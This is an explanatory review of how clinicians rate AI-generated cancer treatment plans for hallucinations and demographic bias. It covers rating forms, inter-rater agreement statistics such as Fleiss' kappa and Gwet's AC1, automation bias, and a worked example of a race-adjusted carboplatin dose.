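Ehsan and colleagues spent more than 30 hours over 18 rounds writing scales for four tasks, one of which was a treatment decision for a patient whose cancer had spread to the spine. For that task, the "output accuracy" scale gives its lowest mark to an answer with no citations and its next lowest to an answer whose citations are all invented or irrelevant, so a plan with only made-up references scores higher than a plan with none. The team deliberately did not score whether the recommendation was right, because the case had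 no single best treatment. They also had no separate item for demographic bias, but suggested that the scores for comprehensiveness and accuracy might reflect it.

### Yes/no flags

Clinicians can use a form with yes/no flags to record whether particular faults are present. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a short form of this kind. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. They filled in the form for 356 of 7,545 notes, marking accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. They also rated, from 0 to 5, the harm each error could do if left uncorrected.

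A form like this takes little time to fill in and produces a count that a hospital can act on. But the physicians rated fewer than 5% of the notes. If they tended to fill in the form when they had noticed a problem, the measured error rate would be too high. If they did it on quiet days, when they had read the draft carefully, the sample would be weak evidence about busy days.

Google's *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care* (Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) used a longer form to rate cancer treatment plans. Breast oncologists wrote 50 fictional cases, 30 of untreated patients and 20 of patients whose cancer had progressed despite treatment. AMIE, a conversational medical system that ran on the now outdated PaLM 2 model, answered questions about each case, as did two internal medicine trainees, two oncology fellows (doctors in specialist training) and two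 experienced oncologists. Five breast cancer specialists then rated the answers using the form's 19 questions. Each question had two to five options, which the team reduced to favourable or unfavourable.

Two items in the safety group, "No Demographic Bias" and "No Hallucinations", cover these faults directly. AMIE got a favourable rating 97% of the time on each, and all the human groups got 100%. Raters could also catch a hallucination indirectly through other items, such as whether the answer fits the tumour's molecular status (for example, whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors). AMIE passed that item 92% of the time, so the raters probably failed some answers for getting the tumour's biology wrong without calling the mistake a hallucination.

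The two 97% scores are weaker evidence than they look. AMIE named broad types of chemotherapy but did not give doses, schedules, or the total length of radiation treatment, so it had fewer chances to invent details. Palepu and colleagues also wrote the cases to focus on treatment decisions rather than ancestry, so reviewers had little opportunity to detect bias. The main text does not mention blinding.

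The items on bias and hallucination can't replace a full review. Trainees scored 100% on both but 0% on "Not Harmful", where AMIE scored 76%. The trainees' plans were consistent with the facts of the case but recommended poor treatment for the cancer.

Whether a rater flags an error also depends on what they take "hallucination" to mean. Of the 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries of primary care records, a rater called only one a hallucination. That summary attributed an increased dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to worsening blood sugar, but the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the first one and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. If the form only has a box for hallucinations, raters may not record the other ten inaccuracies.

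### Criteria written for one patient

A third kind of instrument lists what a good plan for a particular patient should and should not contain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, as do de Almeida and colleagues in their breast cancer study.

Ideally, oncologists would write such criteria, but their time is expensive. De Almeida and colleagues instead had Gemini 3.5 Flash write criteria covering recommended treatments, unsuitable treatments and reasonable alternatives. They gave it each patient's summary, the real treatment decisions from the clinic, and access to the web and the medical literature. The systems under test had only the summary and, in most set-ups, search tools. The process produced 1,147 criteria, usually about 15 per patient, each worth between −10 and +10 points.

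A language model then judged which criteria each plan met. A plan's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. For the woman with breast cancer, a short invented list might give 8 points for recommending whole-breast radiation, 10 for a hormone-lowering pill and 6 for a genomic test. It might subtract 9 for recommending a drug that targets HER2, which her tumour does not overproduce. A plan that recommends the radiation, the pill and the HER2 drug would score (8 + 10 − 9) / 24, or about 0.38.

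Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best average, 0.594, in a set-up where it could create helper agents for parts of the case and pass the draft to a fact-checker. Across all systems, plans averaged 0.545 for stage I cancer and 0.441 for stage III, perhaps because stage III cases leave more decisions open.

A score of 0.594 means that the plans earned, on average, about three-fifths of the available points after deductions, not that 59.4% of the plans were right. Some of the lost points may reflect the criteria rather than the plans, because de Almeida and colleagues have not yet compared Gemini's criteria with ones that physicians write. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also one of the models tested, so its plans were scored against criteria it had helped to write, although it did not get the highest score.

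Individual criteria are good for catching omissions, since the list states what the plan must include, but they are worse for catching hallucinations. Nobody would think to write "does not claim vessel invasion" for a patient who has none, so the invented finding would not count against the plan unless it led to a treatment on the list. The 17 wrong justifications that the oncologist found would probably have passed too, because the recommendations themselves were correct.

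The criteria can also be demographically biased, because they came partly from what doctors at one private clinic had done. If a doctor there had given a poorer patient a cheaper treatment for no medical reason, a model could score higher for doing the same.

A flag is the best of these instruments for finding hallucinations, provided that the reviewer must quote the flagged sentence and state what contradicts it or where she looked for support. A second reviewer can then check her judgment. Adding criteria specific to the patient helps reviewers find omissions. A flag for bias is also useful, but it only catches bias that is visible in a single plan.

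### Settling disagreements

Suppose one reviewer flags the boost, another accepts it, and the third isn't sure. Teams can take a majority vote, ask a senior clinician to decide, or have the reviewers talk until they agree. Each method can correct a slip, such as a missed line in the pathology report. The two physicians in Ehsan and colleagues' study scored separately, then discussed their differences and always reached a consensus.

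Discussion has a cost, because the more senior or more stubborn doctor may prevail, and a final consensus hides how much the reviewers disagreed at first. A team should therefore publish the independent scores along with the agreed ones. (Disagreement among expert raters is often large.)

Settling disagreements also requires more than one rating of each answer. Palepu and colleagues collected three ratings of each AMIE answer but only one of each clinician's answer. If a rater was careless with a clinician's answer, there was no other rating to check it against.

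### The cost of checking

The oncologist in De Almeida and colleagues' study took 15 hours and 45 minutes to review the ten plans, or about 1 hour and 35 minutes each. Individual reviews took from 45 minutes to two and a half hours. At that average, the imaginary hospital's three reviewers would need a combined 380 hours or so to read 80 plans each, which is more than nine weeks of full-time work for one person. This is a large part of why studies use few cases and ask for quick scores.

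The time needed to check a plan matters especially in a clinic, where no oncologist can spend an hour and a half on one draft. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that doctors may prefer to search trusted sources themselves.

Ehsan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the treatment decision for the patient with cancer in the spine. The chatbots' first answers were vague, and the physicians had to ask follow-up questions, check the citations and look for contradictions. The team judged that this work cancelled out any time saved. The chatbots' summaries of radiology reports and consultation notes were much better, scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy.

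That judgement rests on only one case per task, tested on versions of the chatbots from August 2024 and March 2025. Each scoring session took about two hours, including discussion, but the researchers did not time a physician making the same decision without AI. Better models need fewer follow-up questions, though a doctor still has to check their answers.

### Errors that clinicians miss

Reviewers in a study know that their job is to find faults, while a doctor with a full waiting room mostly wants to finish the plan. Several studies of other medical documents suggest that doctors in this position let errors through.

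In a 2025 simulation that Medical Economics reported, 20 doctors used AI drafts to answer patient messages and missed errors in some of the drafts. Nineteen found the drafts helpful, and 75% thought them safe to use. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a better model's remaining errors could be harder to catch, because doctors would see fewer errors and read less carefully.

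Residents at NYU Langone Health in New York edited summaries of hospital stays for 100 general medicine admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. They changed a smaller share of the text in the AI's drafts than in physicians' drafts, but the senior physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that had started with AI. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports a similar failure in emergency care, where doctors missed some errors before the summaries reached patients.

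Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied a tool already in routine use at Mount Sinai in New York, which summarises patients' charts inside the hospital's record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results of their preprint. The tool wrote 706 summaries and drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. The researchers used software to split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small factual units, and the software flagged 11.79% of the units as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. This rate is uncertain because the team had checked the software against physicians on just five summaries, where the two agreed on 96.95% of units.

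Of the clinicians who answered a survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. The second figure seems high given that a typical summary had seven flagged items, though Yesil Science interprets it as a sign of scepticism. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% had the same meaning as the first version, so a doctor's approval of one summary is weak evidence that the next one for the same patient would be acceptable.

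None of these studies shows how often oncologists miss a hallucination in a treatment plan. To measure that, researchers need to plant errors themselves so they know how many there are to find. In an ordinary review, a plan with a made-up finding that no reader notices is counted as error-free.

Oncology could borrow the design of the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned AI-trained physicians to receive advice from a language model, either with or without errors. The physicians could choose whether to use it. Comparing the two groups' diagnoses measures how much the bad advice affected decisions, which matters more to patients than whether a doctor noticed the errors. An oncology version could give half the doctors a plan with the invented vessel invasion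 and count how many prescribed the boost.

A review panel can estimate how many hallucinations it misses by including some plans with hallucinations planted in them. If the reviewers catch 70% of the planted hallucinations and flag hallucinations in 7% of the other plans, the true rate in those plans is closer to 10% (7% / 0.7). This assumes that the planted hallucinations are as hard to spot as natural ones and that the reviewers raise no false alarms.

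## How far expert raters agree

Experts who read the same treatment plan often disagree about whether it contains a hallucination. In the clearest example from cancer care, Dinc and colleagues in Erlangen had four senior radiation oncologists rate GPT-5's plans for 60 real patients, ten each with brain, breast, lung, prostate, and rectal or anal cancer, and ten with metastases. Each oncologist independently scored every plan from 1 to 4 for correctness and comprehensiveness and recorded whether it contained a hallucination. The paper gives no definition of hallucination for the raters to apply.

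The plans averaged 3.24 for correctness and 3.59 for comprehensiveness. The answers about hallucination are harder to interpret.

### Three rates from 24 flags

Four raters each gave a yes/no answer for each of 60 plans, and 24 of the 240 answers were "yes". No two raters flagged the same plan, so 24 plans had one flag and 36 had none. The rate is therefore 10% if it counts answers, 40% if it counts plans flagged by at least one rater, and 0% if it counts plans flagged by two or more.

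| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often did a rater flag a plan? | 24 / 240 | 10% |
| How many plans did at least one rater flag? | 24 / 60 | 40% |
| How many plans did two or more raters flag? | 0 / 60 | 0% |

The abstract describes hallucinations as rare and includes the 10% figure and the lack of a majority on any case. The 40% figure appears only later in the paper.

The 10% is the chance that a rater picked at random flags a plan picked at random. It is not the share of plans that contain a hallucination. To get a share of plans, a team has to choose a consensus threshold, the number of raters who must flag a plan before it counts as faulty. Dinc and colleagues report the results for one, two, three and four raters. (They call two out of four a majority, though it is only half.)

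When one rater's flag is enough to count a plan as flagged, the rate depends on the size of the panel. If each rater independently flags 10% of plans, four raters together will flag about 34% and ten will flag about 65%. A hospital with a larger panel would therefore appear to have a worse model, even if the plans were the same.

A higher threshold protects against one rater's mistake, but it can discard a correct flag. Suppose one oncologist checks the 58-year-old woman's pathology report and finds no mention of the vessel invasion that the plan gives as the reason for a boost. The other three find the boost reasonable and don't check the report. The plan contains a hallucination, but with a threshold of two it counts as clean. All four raters can also miss the same hallucination, so even the 40% is not an upper limit.

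### Working out Fleiss' kappa

Raw agreement is a poor guide when a fault is uncommon, because raters who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

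To find the observed agreement, count pairs of raters. Four raters form six pairs. On a plan that nobody flagged, all six pairs agree, so the agreement is 1. On a plan with one flag, the three raters who said "no" form three agreeing pairs, and the rater who said "yes" disagrees with each of them, so the agreement is 3/6, or 0.5. The average over all plans is

P_o = (36 × 1 + 24 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.80

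Chance agreement depends on the overall share of each answer, which was 10% "yes" and 90% "no". Two raters who answered at random in these proportions would both say "yes" 1% of the time and both say "no" 81% of the time.

P_e = 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82

κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.02 / 0.18 = −0.111

The raters agreed on 80% of pairs, slightly less than if they had placed the same number of flags at random. They flagged 24 ratings, 10% of the total, and other patterns of 24 flags would have given very different levels of agreement.

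| Pattern of the 24 flags | Plans flagged by anyone | Plans flagged by two or more | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each of 24 plans (the actual result) | 40% | 0% | −0.11 |
| Two on each of 12 plans | 20% | 20% | 0.26 |
| Three on each of 8 plans | 13% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Four on each of 6 plans | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |

The four oncologists made 24 flags across 60 plans, and their kappa was the lowest possible for that number of flags. If all four had flagged the same six plans, kappa would have been 1 and there would be little doubt about the hallucination rate.

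For these figures, the text of the published paper is more reliable than its table. The table prints 0.111 for hallucinations and 0.016 for comprehensiveness, but the text gives both as negative. The calculation above confirms the minus sign for hallucinations, and the table in the August 2025 preprint by Dinc and colleagues includes both minus signs.

Fleiss' kappa for correctness was 0.083, also close to chance. It probably exaggerates the disagreement here, because it ignores the order of the scores. If two doctors give a plan 3 and 4, that counts as complete disagreement, just as 1 and 4 would. The yes/no question about hallucination doesn't allow for near agreement like this.

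### Kappa when the fault is rare

Kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other, even if raters rarely disagree. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* says that Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, can mislead in the diagnosis of rare diseases for this reason. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, a study of animal welfare checks by three raters, found the same problem with Fleiss' kappa.

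Suppose GPT-5's plans had been almost perfect and the four oncologists had raised a single flag in 240 answers. They would have agreed on 99.2% of pairs, but kappa would have been −0.004. With no flags, kappa would have been undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

The kappa of −0.111 from Erlangen may be just a side effect of how rare the flags were. For data in which one answer dominates, some statisticians prefer measures such as Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement than kappa does. A worked example in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* has high raw agreement and a negative kappa, but an AC1 close to the raw agreement. For the Erlangen flags, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / 0.82, or 0.76, and a paper that reported only this figure could describe the agreement as good.

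In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 clinicians checked the same 30 summaries. The median Cohen's kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, but the intraclass correlation, which compares differences between items with differences between raters, was 0.945. The team attributes the high correlation partly to easy questions about layout, where nearly everyone answered "yes". Agreement was weakest in the medication section, which also had the most hallucinations.

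Agreement can also be measured without choosing between coefficients, by counting how often raters flagged the same plan. Each time one Erlangen oncologist flagged a plan, three colleagues could have flagged it too. Across 24 flags, that gave 72 chances to agree, and no colleague ever did. The lack of agreement is therefore real, regardless of the coefficient used. Studies of rare faults should report this figure alongside kappa.

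The raw disagreement rate in Erlangen was not unusual. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. About 22% of pairs disagreed, compared with 20% in Erlangen. But the HealthBench physicians marked a criterion as unmet 23% of the time, which made chance agreement lower than in Erlangen, so the same formula gives a kappa of roughly 0.4.

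### One strict rater or four

If the four oncologists had each flagged 10% of plans independently, two or more of them would have flagged the same plan by chance in about 5.2% of cases (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³), or about three of the 60 plans. The chance of no overlap on any plan would have been only about 4%.

Dinc and colleagues write in their discussion section that hallucinations were "reported by only one of the four raters", which may explain the lack of overlap. The preprint doesn't contain this sentence. It could mean that only one rater flagged each plan, with different raters flagging different plans. It could also mean that the same rater raised all 24 flags, in which case no overlap was possible. A count of flags per rater would show which reading is correct.

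If one oncologist raised every flag, that oncologist flagged 40% of the plans and the other three flagged none, so the 10% average matches no individual rater's rate. The study would have reported a hallucination rate of zero if a colleague like the other three had replaced the strict oncologist, and about 20% if the panel had included two such strict raters.

The negative Fleiss' kappa would also overstate the disagreement, because it pools everyone's answers into one flag rate of 10%, although no rater would have flagged at that rate. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rate. The strict oncologist would flag 40% of plans and any one colleague would flag none, so the two would agree on 60%. That is exactly the agreement chance predicts from their rates, so Cohen's kappa would be 0.

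One rater's standard can lower the measured agreement among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 responses from mental health chatbots. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the responses a 2 on a five-point scale for how well the chatbot made its limits clear, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist accepted a response that did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is read like kappa, was −0.203 for this scale because the psychiatrists applied different rules, though each was consistent.

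### Why the Erlangen raters disagreed

Several of GPT-5's plans recommended zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bone, at 4 mg every six months for three years. Dinc and colleagues say this schedule is used for osteoporosis, while cancer patients usually receive the drug every 3 to 12 weeks for up to two years. Three of the oncologists called the recommendation incorrect, and one called it a hallucination. All four thought it was wrong and disagreed only about the label, which a written definition could have settled. The recommendation would count as a hallucination if the definition tested plans against guidelines, but not if it tested them against the patient's record, because the recommendation invents nothing about the patient.

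The team says that the hallucination flags usually concerned apparent overtreatment without an explicit reason, and it found few invented drugs or references. The five plans with the lowest correctness scores contained major errors, three in radiotherapy and two in drug treatment, but none had more than one hallucination flag. Most raters therefore seem not to have counted a wrong treatment as a hallucination.

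Differences in knowledge may also affect ratings, since few oncologists follow the literature equally closely for all the cancers in the Erlangen set. For example, doctors give zoledronic acid on the six-monthly schedule to some women after surgery for early breast cancer to reduce the risk of recurrence. The paper doesn't state which patients GPT-5 recommended this schedule for. If any had early breast cancer, a breast specialist might have accepted the recommendation that all four raters rejected.

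Dinc and colleagues instead attribute the low agreement to complex cases having several acceptable treatments. They chose cases without a single established standard of care. In one, a man had low-risk prostate cancer, and GPT-5 recommended treating it. Some raters considered this overtreatment because the guidelines also allow doctors to monitor the cancer instead. Others accepted the plan because the patient had asked for treatment. This explanation accounts well for disagreement about correctness but less well for disagreement about hallucination, because recommending one accepted option over another doesn't involve making anything up.

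HealthBench also gives some reason to doubt that medical uncertainty is the main cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, but on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. The comparison with treatment plans is imperfect, because HealthBench physicians judged answers against written criteria rather than choosing a treatment themselves.

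Missing context is likely to affect plans written from short vignettes. Dinc and colleagues note that GPT-5 sometimes failed to ask for essential facts such as performance status, a measure of how well a patient manages daily life. Without that fact, one rater may imagine a frail patient and judge a plan to be overtreatment, while another imagines a fit patient and judges the same plan to be standard care. Adding the fact to the vignette would remove that disagreement.

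Even so, Borgohain and Mariathas could explain only a small part of the disagreement in HealthBench. Missing context and unclear wording accounted for about 3% of it. Differences in overall strictness between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so a rater as unusual as the one who may have taken part in the Erlangen test would be an exception. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. The researchers cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own verdict on borderline samples only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, and neither paper on the Erlangen test reports a repeat rating, so the consistency of the individual oncologists is also unknown.

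### High agreement on hallucinations in gastrointestinal cases

Doctors can agree closely about hallucinations. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, all now outdated, 67 difficult cases involving gastrointestinal symptoms. Each model answered each case four times, producing 1,876 responses. Two independent groups, with four physicians in total, checked every response for hallucinations and reached a kappa of 0.906.

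The physicians defined hallucination narrowly, as any fabricated information, such as a symptom, an examination or a past drug, judged against the patient's medical record. The records were short, averaging about 575 tokens, and the physicians came from the panel that had selected the cases and prepared the records, so they were probably quick to notice a detail that didn't belong.

The kappa also measures agreement between two groups. One member of a group can catch what another overlooks, so agreement between single physicians might have been lower. The groups initially disagreed on 81 responses (4.3%), which were resolved through discussion after the team had calculated kappa.

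Hallucinations were also common, appearing in 685 responses (37%), so kappa was not lowered as it can be when a category is rare. Their frequency explains only part of the contrast with Erlangen. Kappa would still have been about 0.76 if hallucinations had made up only 10% of verdicts and the groups had disagreed just as often.

Even when raters agree closely on the number of hallucinations, that number may not be clinically important. Yang and colleagues found little or no relationship between whether a response contained a hallucination and whether its diagnosis was wrong. The models often made up details to support a diagnosis, including when the diagnosis was correct.

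Oncologists can also agree closely when they have a definite standard to compare a plan with. *Precision oncology meets Generative AI* (Dehdab, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 99 cases of gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. Two experts scored the recommendations against the tumour board's decision, using set criteria for tests, treatments, timing, drug regimen and fit to the patient. They gave the same score 98.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.978 before they discussed their differences. The oncologists who scored GatorOnco's plans on general scales also agreed fairly well, with coefficients from 0.626 to 0.849.

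Using a tumour board's decision as the standard makes treatment plans easier to score, but it can hide uncertainty about which treatment is best. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers, points out that these decisions reflect local habits and are not necessarily the only correct answer. Two experts may agree that a plan differs from the board's decision without agreeing that it is worse.

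### Training, adjudication and more raters

The history of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide, suggests that better instructions help raters agree. In an early round, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the developers cited two reasons for inconsistent ratings. Clinicians had limited training, and the form did not distinguish clearly between its response options.

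They then rewrote the form. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which clinicians practised together and used 30 specific items with definitions. Some items cover whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. Three of six clinicians rated each of 90 conversations, and after every 30 the team checked whether the raters' standards had drifted apart. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 74.7% of the verdicts. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later account, also credits narrower questions and a form in which earlier answers determine what comes next.

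The developers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and may have shared habits that outside clinicians would not have.

Training alone does not guarantee agreement. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study discussed every scale in a 90-minute session, practised on examples and had detailed descriptions of each score, but their overall alpha was only 0.147. They were rating broad qualities such as empathy and the severity of possible harm, while the VERA-MH clinicians mostly looked for particular behaviours. For treatment plans, this favours a question like "Does the plan include a finding that is absent from the record?" over "Does the plan contain a hallucination?"

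Worked examples would help raters judge borderline cases. Before rating, the Erlangen oncologists could have seen the zoledronic acid recommendation with a note on whether to mark it as a hallucination or as an incorrect dose schedule. They could then have spent their time on harder questions, such as whether the treatment suited the patient.

An adjudicator, such as a senior clinician, can settle factual disputes by checking the record, but the team should calculate agreement between raters first, as Yang and colleagues did. In Erlangen, an adjudicator would have had 24 plans to review and could have reported how many contained a confirmed invention.

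Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of random slips, but it does not resolve a disagreement about what the rating scale means. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the overall reliability was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of all three, where 1 is perfect. By the same arithmetic, it would take nine psychiatrists, and a lot of expert time, to reach 0.75, a common standard for excellent reliability.

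### When a single verdict hides a real difference

Jafari and colleagues object to forcing experts into a consensus. In 96% of the cases where one psychiatrist gave a chatbot response 4 for making its limits clear, another gave it 2. The average of 3 represents neither view. In interviews, one of the three psychiatrists put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. The researchers consider all three positions legitimate and want developers to keep the separate ratings. Disagreement was greatest in some of the most dangerous situations, including responses to suicidal users, where a misleading average could do the most damage.

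The objection is persuasive for some of the Erlangen ratings. If two oncologists would treat a man with low-risk prostate cancer and two would monitor him, a vote cannot make one option right. A clinician who saw the split would know that the plan had left out a reasonable choice, and might also discuss it with the patient, whose wishes matter more here than the panel's average.

Disagreement between experts is harder to justify when they are checking for invented facts. If a treatment plan cites vessel invasion that the patient's pathology report does not mention, an oncologist who misses the discrepancy has made a mistake, however experienced she is. A panel should settle such questions by checking the record, even if most members have to change their answers. For questions of treatment, it should publish each rater's verdict and reason, so that readers can tell whether the panel was divided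 or one member was stricter than the rest.

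## How raters judge demographic bias by reading

A rater who reads a treatment plan for demographic bias has to decide whether the patient's identity should have affected the plan. Sometimes it should, because ancestry or skin colour can matter medically. Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry raises the chance of an inherited BRCA mutation, which can change the surgery and drugs an oncologist recommends for breast cancer. A test question by Pfohl and colleagues describes a Black patient in intensive care who is increasingly short of breath while the oxygen monitor keeps reading 98%. A good answer would mention that these monitors can read too high on dark skin.

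Other differences in care come from false beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who believed the claims rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model that had learned the same claims might recommend a weaker painkiller for a Black patient whose cancer had spread to the bones.

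The same fact can also be a good reason for one decision and a bad reason for another. Doctors usually start a 90-year-old on a lower dose of morphine than a 30-year-old, but age is no reason to leave cancer pain untreated.

### A carboplatin dose in numbers

Suppose two women with ovarian cancer, one White and one Black, are about to start the chemotherapy drug carboplatin. Their age, kidneys and blood tests are identical. Caires, Costalonga and Costa e Silva (2026), in *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity*, give the standard formula, which dates from 1989:

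dose (mg) = target exposure × (kidney filtration + 25)

The target exposure, or AUC, reflects how much of the drug is in the blood and for how long. Kidney filtration is the volume the kidneys clear each minute, in millilitres. The 25 accounts for drug that leaves the body by other routes. At a target exposure of 5 and a filtration of 60, the dose is 5 × (60 + 25), or 425 mg.

Clinics usually estimate filtration from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and seldom measure it directly. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, explain that Black participants in the equation's data had, on average, 15.9% higher measured filtration than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. With the multiplier, the Black woman's estimated filtration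 becomes 69.5 and her dose becomes 5 × (69.5 + 25), or about 473 mg, which is 11% more of a toxic drug than the White woman gets.

*Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations* reports that a US task force of kidney specialists recommended equations without race, and that the 2021 version of CKD-EPI dropped the race multiplier. Mohottige and colleagues report that the old equation substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. Caires and colleagues advise against adjusting for race when dosing carboplatin.

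The 2021 equation still includes age and sex, which help account for differences in muscle mass. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the equation in full. With the same creatinine, an 80-year-old gets an estimate about 12% lower than a 60-year-old of the same sex. At a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, a woman's estimate is about 25% lower than that of a man her age. Specialists accept both differences but reject the 16% difference for race, so a rater can't identify bias by the size of a difference.

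A reader could easily miss the multiplier in a finished plan. The plan might state "carboplatin, AUC 5, 473 mg", and a reviewer who checked the guideline would find the drug and the target correct. If the plan also gave the filtration rate as 69.5, she could recalculate the dose and get the same result, because the multiplier had already changed that rate. The plan need not mention race. To find the problem, she would have to estimate the filtration rate again from the patient's creatinine, age and sex.

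The dose would not look unusual either. In an English study that Caires and colleagues describe, the older Cockcroft-Gault equation, which is still widely used, gave doses that were off by more than 20% for over a quarter of patients. They also describe 565 patients with lung cancer who received carboplatin. Those whose Cockcroft-Gault dose was at least 25 mg higher than their CKD-EPI dose were more likely to stop chemotherapy early (hazard ratio 1.59) and to have low platelets (2.15). Race did not cause those higher doses, but the extra 48 mg in the example is well above 25 mg.

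*Carboplatin dose calculations for patients with lung cancer* found that removing race from the equation could cut a Black patient's dose by more than 90 mg, and raised the concern that the lower dose might be too weak. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) discusses a simulation in which the 2021 equation raised Black patients' odds of being ineligible for the related drug cisplatin by 48%. Nobody had measured these patients' kidney filtration, so the simulation can't show which decisions were right. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* (2026) notes that the people whose data went into such equations typically did not have cancer.

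Costa e Silva and colleagues suggest measuring filtration directly, or adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, when a Black patient's estimate is close to a cut-off. A rater can object to the use of race in the 473 mg dose, but without a better measurement she can't be sure that 425 mg is right for this patient.

### Six kinds of bias and three rating tasks

Pfohl and colleagues divided bias into six kinds so that raters would look for more than openly offensive language. Five physicians and nine US experts in fields such as technology, health and social justice helped develop the forms. The examples below are invented.

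| Kind of bias | Example in a cancer plan |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | The plan states that men cannot get breast cancer. |
| Leaves out some groups' experience | The plan describes radiation damage only as red skin, which is harder to see on dark skin. |
| Stereotypes | The plan assumes that a homeless man will skip his appointments. |
| Omits social causes | The plan blames a late diagnosis on the patient, who had no access to screening. |
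| Accepts a biased premise | A doctor writes that Black patients feel less pain, and the model lowers the opioid dose. |
| Could withhold care or information | The plan offers a shorter course of radiation only to wealthier patients. |

The team added the item on biased premises after reading failed answers from Med-PaLM 2, the successor to Google's Med-PaLM.

Raters use the list in three tasks. In the independent task, they read one answer, mark its bias as significant, minor or absent, and tick the kinds that apply. In the pairwise task, they read two answers to the same question, perhaps one from a model and one from a doctor, and choose the more biased answer or call it a tie.

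For each pair of questions in the counterfactual task, raters record whether the ideal answers differ, how the actual answers differ, and whether the answers show bias. They must therefore decide whether identity is relevant before they judge the model. For the two women with ovarian cancer, the ideal doses are the same. If they were 60 and 80 with the same creatinine, the ideal doses would differ, and giving both the same dose would be a mistake.

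Pfohl and colleagues also published EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 questions and question pairs designed to bring out biased answers. One question is how to detect breast cancer in gay men, although being gay doesn't affect detection. In another, someone from a low-income family is coughing up blood and asks how to get screened for lung cancer without insurance. The answer should take income into account, because advice the person can't afford is of little use. It should also explain that coughing up blood needs prompt diagnosis, since screening is for people without symptoms.

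### How the verdict depends on the rater

The team collected 17,099 ratings, mostly of answers by Med-PaLM 2. Because that model dates from 2023, the ratings are now more useful for learning about raters than about the model. The raters were 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 members of the US public. The physicians worked in general, family, internal or emergency medicine. The equity experts came from fields such as public health, epidemiology and social work, and five also had medical training.

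All three groups rated answers to a mixed set of 240 questions, of which 140 were ordinary medical questions and 100 came from EquityMedQA.

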